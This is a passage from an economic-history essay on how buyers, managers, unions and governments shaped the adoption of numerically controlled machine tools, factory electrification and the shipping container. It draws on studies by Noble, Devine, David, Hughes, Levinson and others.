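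Both methods still required a worker to load the metal and watch the machine. With recording, the knowledge on the tape came from a machinist on the shop floor, while a programmer could supply it from an office, at least in principle.

### Air Force money and managers' wishes

Between 1949 and 1959 the American military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading NC. At first only one machine tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, invested its own money. Then, in 1955, the Air Force switched about $100 million of orders from pattern-copying machines to NC. It also agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 NC machines in its contractors' factories. Builders now had a guaranteed market, and by 1957 the industry was spending eight times as much on research and development as in 1951.

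The Air Force also influenced the form of the technology by demanding one programming language for all its contractors, able to guide a cutter in five directions of movement at once. MIT developed APT to meet this demand, but it needed large computers and highly trained programmers. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, but their senior managers imposed APT because the companies had cost-plus contracts, under which the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a profit. Noble argues that this held back simpler languages for a decade and put NC out of reach of most small firms, which had nobody to reimburse them.

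Almost no one bought record-playback systems. GE sold one complete system, for a machine at the aircraft company Lockheed, and Giddings and Lewis converted it to a form of NC before regular production began. A smaller builder, Gisholt, developed its own version and shelved it around the time Giddings and Lewis bought the company.

Noble thinks managers' wish for control was an important part of the explanation. GE had just lost a bitter strike by 15,000 workers at its Schenectady plant, where Holmes and Peaslee worked, and many of the plant's union leaders were machinists. Holmes recalled that his team did not tell the union about the project. Customers at the demonstrations disliked recording a worker, and one of them said he wanted the machine to do what he said, not what he did. A GE engineer who worked on both systems told Noble that "with record-playback the control of the machine remains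 with the machinist", including its speed and output, whereas NC shifted control to management. Noble adds that many engineers were attached to the idea of a fully automatic factory and thought from the start that recording a craftsman was old-fashioned.

### Was record-playback a real alternative?

Recording a machinist's movements and playing them back would not have worked for the most complex aircraft parts. An ordinary milling machine moves the cutter left and right, back and forth, and up and down. A five-axis machine can also tilt it in two ways. Some aircraft parts need all five movements to change together smoothly, and nobody can turn five handles in step to make the recording.

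Noble accepts this, and also that NC promised bigger savings on the patterns and clamping devices that factories had to make and store, and that the subsidies drew firms in. He says he emphasises control because other histories usually leave it out. That is a good reason to include it, but it doesn't show how much control mattered compared with the other causes. The Air Force had destroyed important records before he began his research, so his evidence about motives depends heavily on what engineers remembered twenty or thirty years later.

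Buyers had practical complaints as well. GE's system contained about 200 electronic tubes, which frightened factory managers who knew nothing about electronics. The recording reproduced any error in the pattern, and the controls added small errors in both recording and playback. GE also tried to sell the system only through machine tool builders and was reluctant to advertise it directly to the factories that might have used it, although Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, believed those factories would have wanted it.

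Early NC had similar faults. An engineer at Giddings and Lewis recalled that anyone who saw the racks of equipment behind the MIT machine would have refused to put it in a machine shop. The Air Force paid for years of work on those faults, but nobody did the same for record-playback. Noble draws a general argument from this, which Rekveld's *roads not taken* quotes at length. People assume that a successful technology must be the best one because engineers reject what doesn't work, businesses reject what doesn't pay, and the market removes businesses that choose badly. Noble replies that powerful sponsors shield their favourites from these tests, so only the other technologies have to prove themselves at once. His description fits record-playback well, though record-playback might still have lost even if the sponsors had treated the two alike.

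The inventor George Devol built a record-playback control for a lathe and then used the same idea in a robot arm. A worker guided the arm through a job such as spot welding, and the robot repeated it. General Motors bought the first one in 1961. Recording thus worked commercially where the movements were hard to describe mathematically, which supports Noble. But the sale also counts against him, because a very large company with a strong union bought a machine that its own workers could teach, so managers' wish for control did not always decide which machines companies bought.

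*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how Japanese builders in the 1960s, with government support, designed numerically controlled (NC) machines for small and medium-sized manufacturers instead of an air force. They left out the expensive sensors that checked the cutter's position and accepted lower precision for a much lower price. In 1975 Japan overtook the United States as the largest producer of computer-controlled lathes, and by 1981 it had more than 60 per cent of the world market, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. The Japanese machines still followed numerical programs, which suggests that the Air Force had more effect on how expensive and complicated American machines became than on whether factories would use NC at all. This isn't an independent test, because the Japanese builders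 knew about the American work.

### Did machinists lose their skill?

Noble's claim about what NC did to workers could be wrong even if he was right about why NC won. The journalist James Fallows reviewed *Forces of Production* in 1984 and defended his review that December in The New York Review of Books. He called the book "a mixture of the masterful and the overstated". He admired its history of how companies came to adopt NC, but was not persuaded by what he took to be its implication, that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers and "deskills" them (takes the skill out of their jobs).

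Noble wrote in 1979 that deskilling had mostly not happened as managers expected. Many companies put unskilled people on the new machines but soon changed their minds. Someone still had to correct for worn cutters, uneven castings and mistakes in the program, and a crash could wreck very expensive equipment.

Operators also kept some control over the pace. The machines had a dial for adjusting the programmed speed, which operators needed to make good parts, and in some shops they all set it at 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by writing programs at 130 per cent of the proper speed, but a machine with its dial at 70 per cent still ran at only 91 per cent of the proper speed. Others locked the dials, which stopped operators from making the corrections that kept parts within tolerance.

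Fallows was replying to a letter from B. Kuttner, president of the Michigan company Computer Tool and Die Systems. Kuttner wrote that Noble had studied the wrong factories. Aerospace plants did separate programming from cutting, but most companies in the tool and die business were job shops, which make small batches to order. Over half had fewer than ten employees. In his experience, these shops switched to NC successfully only when an experienced machinist was in charge, who now planned the cutting as well as doing it.

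Kuttner estimated that job shops had about 90 per cent of NC machines. Fallows answered with a 1983 industry survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the NC equipment, so Kuttner's figure was probably much too high. But those plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, which means smaller plants had about as large a share of NC machines as of machine tools overall. NC had spread well beyond the aircraft companies that first used it, and Kuttner was right that job shops used it, even if he exaggerated how typical they were.

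### Who writes the programs?

In the 1970s, machine tool builders began putting small computers into the machines, an approach called computer numerical control (CNC). Operators could then edit programs at the machine if their employer allowed it.

Noble compared two plants that had the same types of CNC machine, roughly the same number of employees and similar products, including aircraft parts. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed during the evening or night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine would probably stand idle until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely edited programs. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed steps, and produced a corrected tape for a programmer to approve. A programmer there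 told Noble he didn't mind the changes, because the operator knew best.

In 1971 the Norwegian metalworkers' union hired the national computing centre to study the new technology on its behalf, and it later won a formal right to take part in decisions about it. Noble says the arrangement was unusual even for Norway. He gives no productivity figures for either plant, so his comparison shows that both arrangements were possible but not which was more profitable.

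In the late 1960s, Ford directly compared the costs of two ways of programming machine tools. Noble reconstructs the comparison from the account of Ralph Kuhn, a supervisor in Ford's tool and die shop. Kuhn thought Ford's own computer language was too complicated for simple straight cuts, so he spent a few hours teaching a simpler method to two machinists who had never written a program. The machinists and Ford's programming office then each programmed the same three typical parts. The machinists' method took a quarter of the time and cost a fifth as much.

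For the next year and a half, machinists in Kuhn's shop did all the programming for this type of work. As contract negotiations approached, the United Auto Workers union insisted that workers should keep doing the programming, and Ford ordered Kuhn to go back to the office method. The trial covered only three parts, and Kuhn had a grievance. But if his account is right, Ford paid more to keep programming away from the union. This is better evidence of a wish for control than anything Noble found about the choice between record-playback and NC, because the cheaper method had already worked.

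Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, looked at a larger number of factories. She used a 1986–87 national survey of production managers at a random sample of American plants in 21 manufacturing industries, chosen to represent plants of different sizes, and modelled which plants let blue-collar workers write programs. The technology and the product market did not determine this by themselves. Small plants belonging to small firms tended to give workers the most opportunity to program, even after she took technical and economic conditions into account. This agrees with Kuttner's picture of job shops, and Kelley had no commercial interest in selling the machines.

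Differences between countries support the same conclusion. Arndt Sorge, Malcolm Warner and colleagues compared the use of CNC in British and West German factories in the early 1980s. British companies more often gave programming to a separate planning office, while German ones more often left it to operators and foremen. The researchers linked this difference to training, since many German operators, foremen and engineers had come up through the same apprenticeships and could do parts of each other's jobs. They studied a small number of factories, so their evidence is more useful for explaining how the two patterns arose than for measuring how common each was.

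In 1986 Kelley reviewed such case studies from several countries and found no overriding pattern of deskilling, but little sign of a general rise in skill. The results varied with the type of machine, labour relations, unexpected technical problems and how each factory had already organised work. An employer that already separated planning from cutting was likely to keep them separate when it used a new machine.

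### The effect on jobs

A plant could let its machinists write programs and still employ fewer machinists. Boustan and colleagues studied how computerised tools affected employment across American metalworking from about 1970. They could not just compare firms that bought the tools with firms that didn't, since a firm may buy them because it is already growing.

So they estimated how exposed each of seven industries was to computerised tools, without using data on the industry's own purchases. They combined the mix of tools the industry used in 1958 with the speed at which Japanese, German and Italian exports of each type of tool became computerised. Aircraft makers, for example, relied on boring and milling machines, which became computerised early. By 1990 their exposure was about ten percentage points higher than car makers'.

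Converted from the logarithmic scale that the study uses, a difference of ten points went with the following changes in an industry:

| Outcome | Change with ten points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | up about 9% |
| Production workers | down about 11% |
| All workers | down about 6%, too uncertain to distinguish from no change |
| Workers with a high school education or less | down about 14–21% |
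| College graduates | up about 19% |
| Non-union workers | down about 15% |
| Union workers | no measurable change |

The results for productivity and production jobs held up when Boustan and colleagues changed their method in several ways. The study covered only seven industries, and some other results did not hold up. The gain for college graduates disappeared when they left out the most exposed industry, which makes precision mechanisms. An earlier version of the paper, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, reported that total employment rose, but later versions do not. The version that *The Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted in 2025 keeps the findings on productivity, production jobs and the protection of union members.

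Across 722 local labour markets, computerised tools accounted for about two-thirds of the average fall in the share of people working in metal manufacturing between 1970 and 2000. Places that lost more of these jobs gained jobs in other kinds of manufacturing, and overall employment didn't change measurably. These are totals for places, so a machinist who lost a job in an aircraft plant may not have gained one in a plastics factory. Some workers went back to school. A ten-point increase in exposure to the tools raised the proportion enrolled in higher education by 2.5 points, from an average of about 5 per cent.

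Unions may have protected their members by slowing the purchase of new tools or by bargaining over what followed. Boustan and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they suspect it was bargaining. When General Motors planned to bring computerised tools into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union did not oppose them but negotiated job guarantees, and payments for workers who agreed to leave.

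### Who had a choice, and over what?

A few large buyers chose the design of American machine tools, and each plant organised its own jobs. The four tests of choice give different results for these two decisions.

Makers of complex aircraft parts had no workable alternative to NC, but most other factories could have used something simpler. David Gossard, an engineer who developed a later form of record-playback, estimated that about 80 per cent of uses outside aerospace needed, at most, curved cutting in two directions with a separate setting for depth. The Air Force could also have survived a different choice, because it had no competitors. In 1951 Thomas Edwards, its monitor for the MIT project, urged it to develop recording methods as a cheaper option. People who tried to sell such systems without Air Force support were in a much weaker position. Hans Trechsel, who designed most of Gisholt's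 system, set up his own company and went bankrupt more than once.

It is less clear that choosing record-playback would have changed the result for machinists. A 1968 British study cited by Noble found that machinists kept both their usual pay scale and control of the whole job only on machines with record-playback or another simple control that they could set themselves, but it found only six record-playback machines. GE's engineers, however, promoted record-playback as a way to multiply the work of a few outstanding machinists and hire cheaper operators for the rest. A company could have employed one expert to make tapes and forbidden everyone else to touch them. Noble wrote in the preface to the reissued *Forces of Production* that alternative technologies reflect changes in social relations and do not cause them by themselves.

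The Air Force's choice kept American machines expensive and complicated for other firms into the 1970s, when cheaper Japanese designs and microprocessors became available. A small metalworking company in 1960 had to choose among machines designed for someone else, and an insurer that buys a claims agent today is in a similar position. The insurer can't redesign the underlying model, but it can decide whether a handler who finds a repeated mistake may correct the agent's instructions.

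Plants could clearly choose whether to let operators program the machines, since Lynn and Kongsberg used the same types of machine but made different choices. Kongsberg is weak evidence that a plant could give operators control and stay in business, because the state owned it. The small American firms in Kelley's survey are better evidence, because they had no state owner and let their workers program more often than large firms did. The choice affected how skilled the operators' jobs were and whether a machine stood idle overnight. A single plant had much less influence over how many machinists the industry employed.

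The difference lasted longer in some places than in others. Operators at Kongsberg still edited their programs when Noble visited in 1978, seven years after the union's project began. Ford's experiment lasted a year and a half. Noble also describes an American company that let a group of workers on NC machines schedule their own work, without foremen or a punch clock, and trained them in some programming. Morale improved, and staff turnover, absence and scrap all fell, but the company ended the arrangement after a few years. The company said that extending the scheme and its bonus would cost too much, while the union's representative said that the company was losing control over its workers. No competitor forced either American company to go back to its old way of working.

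## Who decided what electricity did to factories and cities?

Machine tools in a modern factory can stand almost anywhere, because each has its own electric motor. In 1900 most American factories still ran all their machines from one steam engine or water wheel, which largely determined where the machines stood. Over the next three decades electricity replaced steam and water as the main source of power in American manufacturing. Thousands of factory owners made their own decisions about the change, and so did the companies that sold them power and the governments that licensed those companies. No single buyer drove it the way the Air Force later drove numerical control.

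### From shafts to wires

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the old system worked. The engine turned a steel or iron shaft, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion from this line shaft to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts and belts turned from morning to night even if only one machine was working, and a broken shaft stopped every machine in the room. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through these holes.

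Electric motors changed this in three stages:

1. **Electric line shaft drive.** From the 1880s some owners replaced the steam engine with one or two large motors and kept all the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive.** One motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. By 1892 General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 departments. Managers could stop one department while the others kept working.
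3. **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, and the overhead shafts disappeared.

Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while machines in a group rarely all reached their peak loads at once. Unit drive saved energy, but energy was usually only 0.5 to 3 per cent of manufacturing costs.

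The larger gain came from the layout. Builders had stacked factories several floors high to keep the shafts short, and had braced the walls and roofs to carry the weight. Once wires replaced the shafts, they could put up light single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. A casting that used to go upstairs for drilling and back down for grinding could now move in a straight line. Overhead cranes could run where the belts had been. Some owners gained even without a new building. The US Government Printing Office, for example, fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

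### Why it took forty years

By Devine's figures, electric motors supplied the following shares of the power that drove machinery in American factories:

| Year | Electric share |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent a year afterwards, rising by 72 per cent in the 1920s alone. Total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together, grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year in the following decade (David and Wright 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something that affected nearly all of them.

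The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that this took about forty years from the first power stations because factory owners were behaving sensibly. Most already had plants that worked, and the biggest savings required a new building.

In an invented example, a mill owner in 1905 has a steam-driven mill that makes a bale of cloth for $80 in wages, coal and cotton. A new electric mill would cut that to $70, but paying for the building and machinery would add $20, for a total of $90. The owner should keep the old mill, since the money that built it is already spent. For someone without a mill, a new steam mill would cost $80 plus $20 a bale, so the electric one is $10 cheaper. Even if new electric mills push the price of a bale down to $90, the old mill still covers its running costs. It can keep operating until it needs rebuilding, when its owner faces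 the same choice as someone without a mill.

Owners who wanted to switch earlier had other problems. In 1901 toolmakers still mostly built machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range to individual motors. Few architects and engineers had designed an electric factory. Many owners compromised with group drive and left the old equipment in place, which added to their capital but little to their output.

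North Carolina's cotton mills largely fit David's argument. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses state reports to follow 714 mills between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to mills that did not. Mills that ran on electricity alone were about 11 per cent more productive than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water had no measurable advantage. The second result compares different mills, so better management may explain part of it. After 1915 the great majority of new mills used electricity from the start. Of the 136 that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had bought an old factory.

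The delay also had a cause outside the factory, as only some counties were near an early hydroelectric plant and could get cheap power sooner. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied 156 industries in large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. By 1900, industries that had always needed more power had pulled further ahead of the rest in counties near a plant than elsewhere, as expected if electricity raised productivity. By 1920, productivity in an industry at the 75th percentile of energy use had grown about 10 per cent faster, relative to one at the 25th percentile, in counties within 70 kilometres of a plant.

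When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without considering location, they found the same long delay that other researchers had. They conclude that the gains came quickly wherever power was cheap, and that for most factories it wasn't cheap until later. This does not refute David, because part of the early gain may have been a lower energy bill, and the data do not show which factories had rebuilt. But it does mean that many owners who seemed to be waiting had little to gain from electrifying until a power company reached them. In Damron's data on other industries, only factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity.

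Power companies had some control over what electricity did to factories. In 1909 factories generated 64 per cent of the electricity for their motors, but by 1919 they bought 57 per cent of it. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation without charge. In North Carolina the Southern Power Company invested in cotton mills to sell them electricity.

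Nobody has settled how much of the 1920s boom electricity caused. David linked about half of the acceleration in productivity to the installation of motors, because productivity sped up more in industries that installed more of them. David and Wright add that the end of mass immigration made labour scarce. Real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade before, so employers had a strong reason to reorganise. The economist Richard Langlois gives more credit to America's tolerance for new firms destroying old ones, in a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023). Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth* compared factory electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus. If motors alone had been enough, the gains in the five countries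 should have been more similar.

Economists now use this history to argue that AI agents will also pay off late, and it may help explain why many firms have measured only small effects so far. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, expects the benefits to lag, perhaps by many years, until companies change their procedures and lawmakers settle questions such as who is bound by a contract that an agent has negotiated. A company can rent an agent without putting up a building, which should make adoption faster than it was with electricity. But adoption could also be slower, because a mill eventually wears out and forces its owner to choose again. A firm's data and procedures don't wear out, as David pointed out about computers, so the firm can keep them indefinitely.

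### Berlin, Chicago and London

From the 1880s, engineers in Berlin, Chicago and London could buy much the same generators, cables and lamps. *Networks of Power* (Hughes, 1983) compares what the three cities did with them.

In Chicago, Samuel Insull took over one of the competing electricity companies in 1892, then bought out its rivals and built very large power stations. He understood that most of the cost of electricity was in the equipment, which cost nearly as much idle as running. Homes used light in the evening, trams used the most power at rush hour and factories used it by day, so a station that served all three was busy for most of the day. He cut prices to attract more customers of each kind. He also campaigned for state regulation, which would protect an approved monopoly from the city council.

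Berlin gave a private company the right to lay cables under its streets in return for a share of the income. The company concentrated on large factories and transport and took less interest in poorer households. The city bought it in 1915.

In London, Parliament licensed many small suppliers for separate districts and gave local authorities the right to buy out the private suppliers after a fixed number of years. Investors had little reason to build a huge station for a small district when the local authority might soon buy it. Just before the First World War, Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers and 10 different frequencies, so an appliance that worked in one street might not work in another. Suppliers made much of their money by selling expensive light to hotels, public buildings and the wealthy.

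Hughes titled his chapter on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology" and his chapter on London "The Primacy of Politics". Spinuzzi (2004) objects that this separates technology from politics, which Hughes's own evidence shows to be inseparable. The objection is a good one, because Insull's big stations in Chicago made sense only once he had used politics to obtain a monopoly over a big territory. In *Managing Change*, Hughes similarly describes two consulting engineers who treated finance, institutions and political power as means of bringing their technology into use.

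Three cities are too few to show that political rules alone made the difference. London was older and richer than Chicago, and it had plenty of cheap gas to compete with electric light. Under the same national laws as London, engineers in the north-east of England built a large regional network before 1914, as David and Wright note. British companies could therefore build networks like Insull's where the territory and local politics allowed it, so the laws made London's outcome likely but not inevitable.

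The systems later converged, at least technically. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, which had built most of a national grid by 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. In the meantime, London's manufacturers went without cheap bought power for years. David and Wright note that British manufacturing productivity grew more slowly from 1924 to 1929 than from 1929 to 1937. This fits the grid's late arrival, although the overvalued pound was also hurting British exporters in the 1920s.

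Ownership did not converge in the same way. A private company still supplies Chicago, while Britain nationalised its whole electricity industry in 1948 and began privatising it in 1990. Private and public owners could run the same kind of grid.

### What happened to the workers

Most of the labour that electric motors saved was in carrying things. A 1930s survey cited by Damron put handling materials at over 20 per cent of the average factory's wage bill. Whether workers lost their jobs as a result depended partly on who employed them.

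Fiszbein and colleagues found that productivity rose whether firms had been large or small, but employment grew only in industries and counties where they had been small. Based on an economic model that fits this pattern, they suggest that large firms faced less competition, so they kept the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. After allowing for differences in starting conditions, they found that electricity created more jobs than it destroyed on average, but the new jobs tended to pay less. Within ten years, industries near dams that used a lot of power had a smaller share of medium-skilled workers, such as craftsmen, and a larger share of low-skilled ones. A smaller share of the value these industries produced went to wages.

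Damron studied pay inside the mills and found that after a mill electrified, its best-paid men earned about 5 per cent more and its best-paid women about 3 per cent more, while the lowest wages did not measurably change. He also matched 1,140 plants in other industries between 1915 and 1920, and found that electrifying was associated with a rise of about 17 per cent in average wages and about 25 per cent in output per worker. So workers gained, but owners seem to have kept a good part of the increase. The two studies are compatible, since one measures the mix of jobs in large cities and the other measures pay, mostly in southern mills. Together, though, they make it hard to say in general whether electricity favoured skilled workers.

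Electricity also changed what work people did across the country, an outcome no mill owner chose or could have prevented. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues, in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation*, studied census records from 1910 to 1940 and the length of high-voltage power lines. Because growth also attracted power lines, they used differences in natural potential for hydropower to isolate the effect of electricity. They estimate that electrification could account for more than half of the national increase in operatives (people who run machines) and more than a quarter of the fall in the number of farmers.

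Governments and employers decided other working conditions largely independently of electrification. Damron found that electrification had no effect on the share of mill workers under 16. Meanwhile, North Carolina's legislature raised the minimum working age from 12 in 1903 to 14 in 1919 and 16 in 1937. Britain cut working hours nationally in 1919, and the United States made no comparable cut until the 1930s, although factories in both countries were installing the same sort of equipment. In the southern mills of the 1920s, workers complained of the "stretch-out", in which managers made each person run more machines. Managers chose how many, though unit drive made the change easier to arrange.

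### If nearly everyone ended up with the same motors

A determinist can fairly reply that this variety was temporary. By 1929 electricity drove nearly four-fifths of American factory machinery, Japan had gone at least as far by 1930, and Britain caught up within a decade. On this view, London's 10 frequencies were a minor historical detail, and an owner who rejected electricity on principle in 1900 would have affected only their own factory.

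That is right about adoption but much weaker on when factories changed, how they used the motors and who owned the supply. Applying the four tests to each decision separately shows this.

| Decision | Who held it | Workable alternative? | Survivable? | Changed the result? | Lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a factory used electricity | Owner | Steam or water | For a time | Not for the industry | No |
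| When it switched | Owner, once a utility offered cheap power | Yes | Yes, while the old plant held up | Yes, for that plant | Years, sometimes decades |
| How it arranged the machines | Owner, mainly when building | Yes | Yes | Yes, in output and in the work | Often as long as the building |
| What workers got from it | Owner, with lawmakers and the labour market | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes | Varied |
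| Who supplied a city, and to whom | City or national government | Yes | Yes | Yes, in price and access | Ownership often; technical differences mostly not |

Factory owners had more freedom over timing than a national graph suggests. A Maine shoe factory still drove its machines from an electric line shaft in 1962, according to a former employee whom Devine consulted. Group drive also had defenders. In 1926 a General Electric engineer reviewed both methods and concluded it was hard to say which was better without knowing a factory's conditions.

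Electricity didn't determine the size of firms either. Electric motors let Ford build enormous plants, but they also helped small factories stay in business. When large Japanese match companies tried to take over their home market in the 1920s, many small factories survived by buying German match-making machines and running them on small motors.

Cities had more freedom than factory owners because they faced less competition. A mill that sold expensive cloth lost customers to its competitors, but a Londoner who disliked the local electricity supply could not easily buy Chicago's. Parliament could therefore leave a poor arrangement in place for more than forty years, at the cost of households and manufacturers who had no say in it. A national government had to make the change, because none of the 65 suppliers could have built the grid alone.

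## Could ports refuse the shipping container?

A port that rejected a new technology risked losing its business in a way that a city electricity supplier did not. Londoners in 1910 could not buy their electricity from Chicago, but a shipowner who disliked London's docks could send the ship to another port.

Until the 1950s dockers loaded most manufactured goods by a method called break-bulk, which had changed little in centuries. Lorries brought sacks, barrels and crates to the pier. Dockers sorted them, stacked a load on a board or in a sling, and hooked it to a winch that swung it into the ship's hold, where more dockers carried each piece to its place and packed it by hand. At the next port another crew reversed the process. *Estimating the Effects of the Container Revolution on World Trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2013) reports that a ship often spent two-thirds of its working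 time in port. It also cites an estimate for sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy in France, in which the ports accounted for 49 per cent of the cost and the ocean voyage for only 24 per cent.

Dock work was exhausting and dangerous, dockers stole a good deal of the cargo, and unions defended rules that made employers hire more men than they needed. Handling a ton of cargo in New York took almost 50 per cent longer in 1956 than in 1950, according to a New York Review of Books review of Marc Levinson's *The Box* (2006), the standard history of the container.

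In April 1956 the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 containers from Newark to Houston on a converted oil tanker. Levinson's best-known figures compare the cost of loading: $5.83 a ton for a break-bulk ship and 15.8 cents for McLean's, as Hicks relates in *Innovations in transportation*. That is a thirty-seventh of the cost, but only for loading. The whole journey did not become 37 times cheaper, and economists who studied ocean freight rates found only a small fall. Shippers gained more from faster journeys and less theft. Bernhofen and colleagues took the following figures from reports by the consultants McKinsey on Britain and Europe:

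| Measure | 1965 | 1970–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo moved by dock labour | 1.7 tons an hour | 30 tons an hour |
| European ports loading for Australia | 11 | 3 |
| Journey from Europe to Australia | 70 days | 34 days |
| Insurance on imports, Australia–Europe route | £0.24 a ton | £0.04 a ton |

### One size of box

A container saves little if the crane, lorry or railway wagon at the other end can't handle it. Early shipping lines each chose the size that suited them. The first ships built to carry only containers used 35-foot boxes, the longest that American highways allowed, while other companies preferred much smaller ones that a forklift could move.

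In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board, after consulting shipping lines, truckers, railways and trailer makers, settled on boxes 8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long. It then restricted its shipbuilding subsidies to container ships designed for those sizes. In 1964 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the same lengths, plus a few smaller sizes that the Europeans wanted, but not the 35-foot box. It agreed rules on strength and lifting in 1965. Once the sizes were standard, leasing companies could buy containers in bulk and rent them out, so a shipper no longer had to own any.

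Officials and companies therefore chose the container's form by bargaining, and they could have chosen other dimensions. But a port that opened a terminal in 1970 had to build for the ISO box or do without the ships that carried it. Between 1966 and 1983, 122 of the 157 countries that Bernhofen and colleagues studied began to handle containers.

To measure the effect on trade, they recorded the year each country first handled containers at a port or railway terminal, then compared trade between pairs of countries before and after both had done so. The container raised trade between rich countries by about 700 per cent over 20 years, and trade worldwide by about half that.

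The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Bernhofen and colleagues could not distinguish the size of the rise in trade in products that don't fit in a container, such as finished cars, from the rise in products that do. They suggest that cheap transport of car parts also increased trade in cars, which is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if something else had increased trade between these countries at the same time. The version of the study published in the *Journal of International Economics* (Bernhofen and colleagues, 2015) also reports large effects. Even if the true figure is much smaller than 700 per cent, a trading country had a strong reason to adopt the container at some port, but much less reason to care which one.

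### How New York lost its port to New Jersey

Container ships need deeper water than older ships, and their terminals need a great deal of land for cranes and stacks of boxes. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) uses the need for deep water to measure how container ports affected the places around them. Simply comparing places with and without container ports would mislead, because ports might have adopted containers where the region was already growing. The paper therefore looks at ports that were very deep before containers existed, deeper than the ships of the time could use. That depth made a port cheaper to convert and should have had little other effect on local growth.

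By this method, counties within 100 kilometres of a container port gained about 70 per cent more population between 1950 and 2010 than they otherwise would have. The gains shrank with distance and disappeared beyond about 300 kilometres. They were largest where there had been few people and factories, probably because land there was cheap. Wages changed little, and many of the extra people must have moved from somewhere else, so the 70 per cent is not a gain for the whole country.

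In 1956 Manhattan had the largest port in the world but no room for a container terminal. In 1960 more than 75 per cent of the cargo entering the New York area came through Manhattan or Brooklyn, but by 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey, according to an article on *The Box* by the economist Peter Orszag. Levinson writes in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York* that city officials "fought doggedly but ultimately unsuccessfully" to keep the shipping industry. In 1963 the city finished an expensive reconstruction of four piers near 14th Street, but by the mid-1970s they were useless for cargo.

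New York City's officials did not ban the container, but they spent money improving the port they already had while the Port Authority, an agency of New York and New Jersey, built for containers across the harbour. Other policies might have kept more traffic in Brooklyn and Manhattan for a few more years, but none would have put a hundred acres of empty land beside the Hudson piers. Levinson thinks losing the traffic severely damaged the city's economy, because factories that had located there partly to be near the docks no longer needed to stay.

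### The ban at Tilbury

London's dockers refused to work at one important container terminal. Two shipping consortia, OCL and ACT, had a new berth for Australian traffic at Tilbury, downriver from London's old docks, and the Transport and General Workers' Union banned its members from working there. In November 1969 an MP complained that the dispute had run since March and had left more than £3 million of investment idle, according to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates. The next month the consortia mothballed the berth, Commercial Motor's *container commentary* (1969) reported.

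The dockers were using the ban to bargain, not to keep containers out of Britain. A junior minister told the Commons that the union had linked the ban to progress on the second stage of a programme for reforming dock work, including the employers' offer to the men in London's enclosed docks. The dockers also wanted the work that containers were moving inland. John Darker, a trade journalist, reported in December 1969 that they claimed the sole right to handle cargo in docks, warehouses and container depots across a corridor 30 miles wide.

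The two sides settled in May 1970, and the first ship from Australia arrived on 1 June. The City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Port of London* (1970) recorded 21 consortium ships in the next seven months. Despite a three-week national dock strike that summer, the number of containers imported through the port rose by half in 1970, to nearly 70,000. Tilbury lost its best new traffic for more than a year because of the ban, but the traffic then came.

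Felixstowe, a small port on the Suffolk coast, did lasting harm to London's position, helped by a legal advantage. Since 1947 most British ports had belonged to a national scheme under which only registered dockers could do dock work, and employers paid them a retainer when there was no work. Felixstowe had been too small to include. *Not More Ports, But Better Ports* (Jamieson, 1996) reports that between 1965 and 1970 dry cargo grew by 11.5 per cent a year at ports outside the scheme and by 0.5 per cent at ports inside it. In 1967 the government gave registered dockers permanent jobs, just as containers were making many of those jobs unnecessary, and London and Liverpool had to go on paying men who had nothing to do. By 1994 Felixstowe handled almost half of Britain's deep-sea container traffic.

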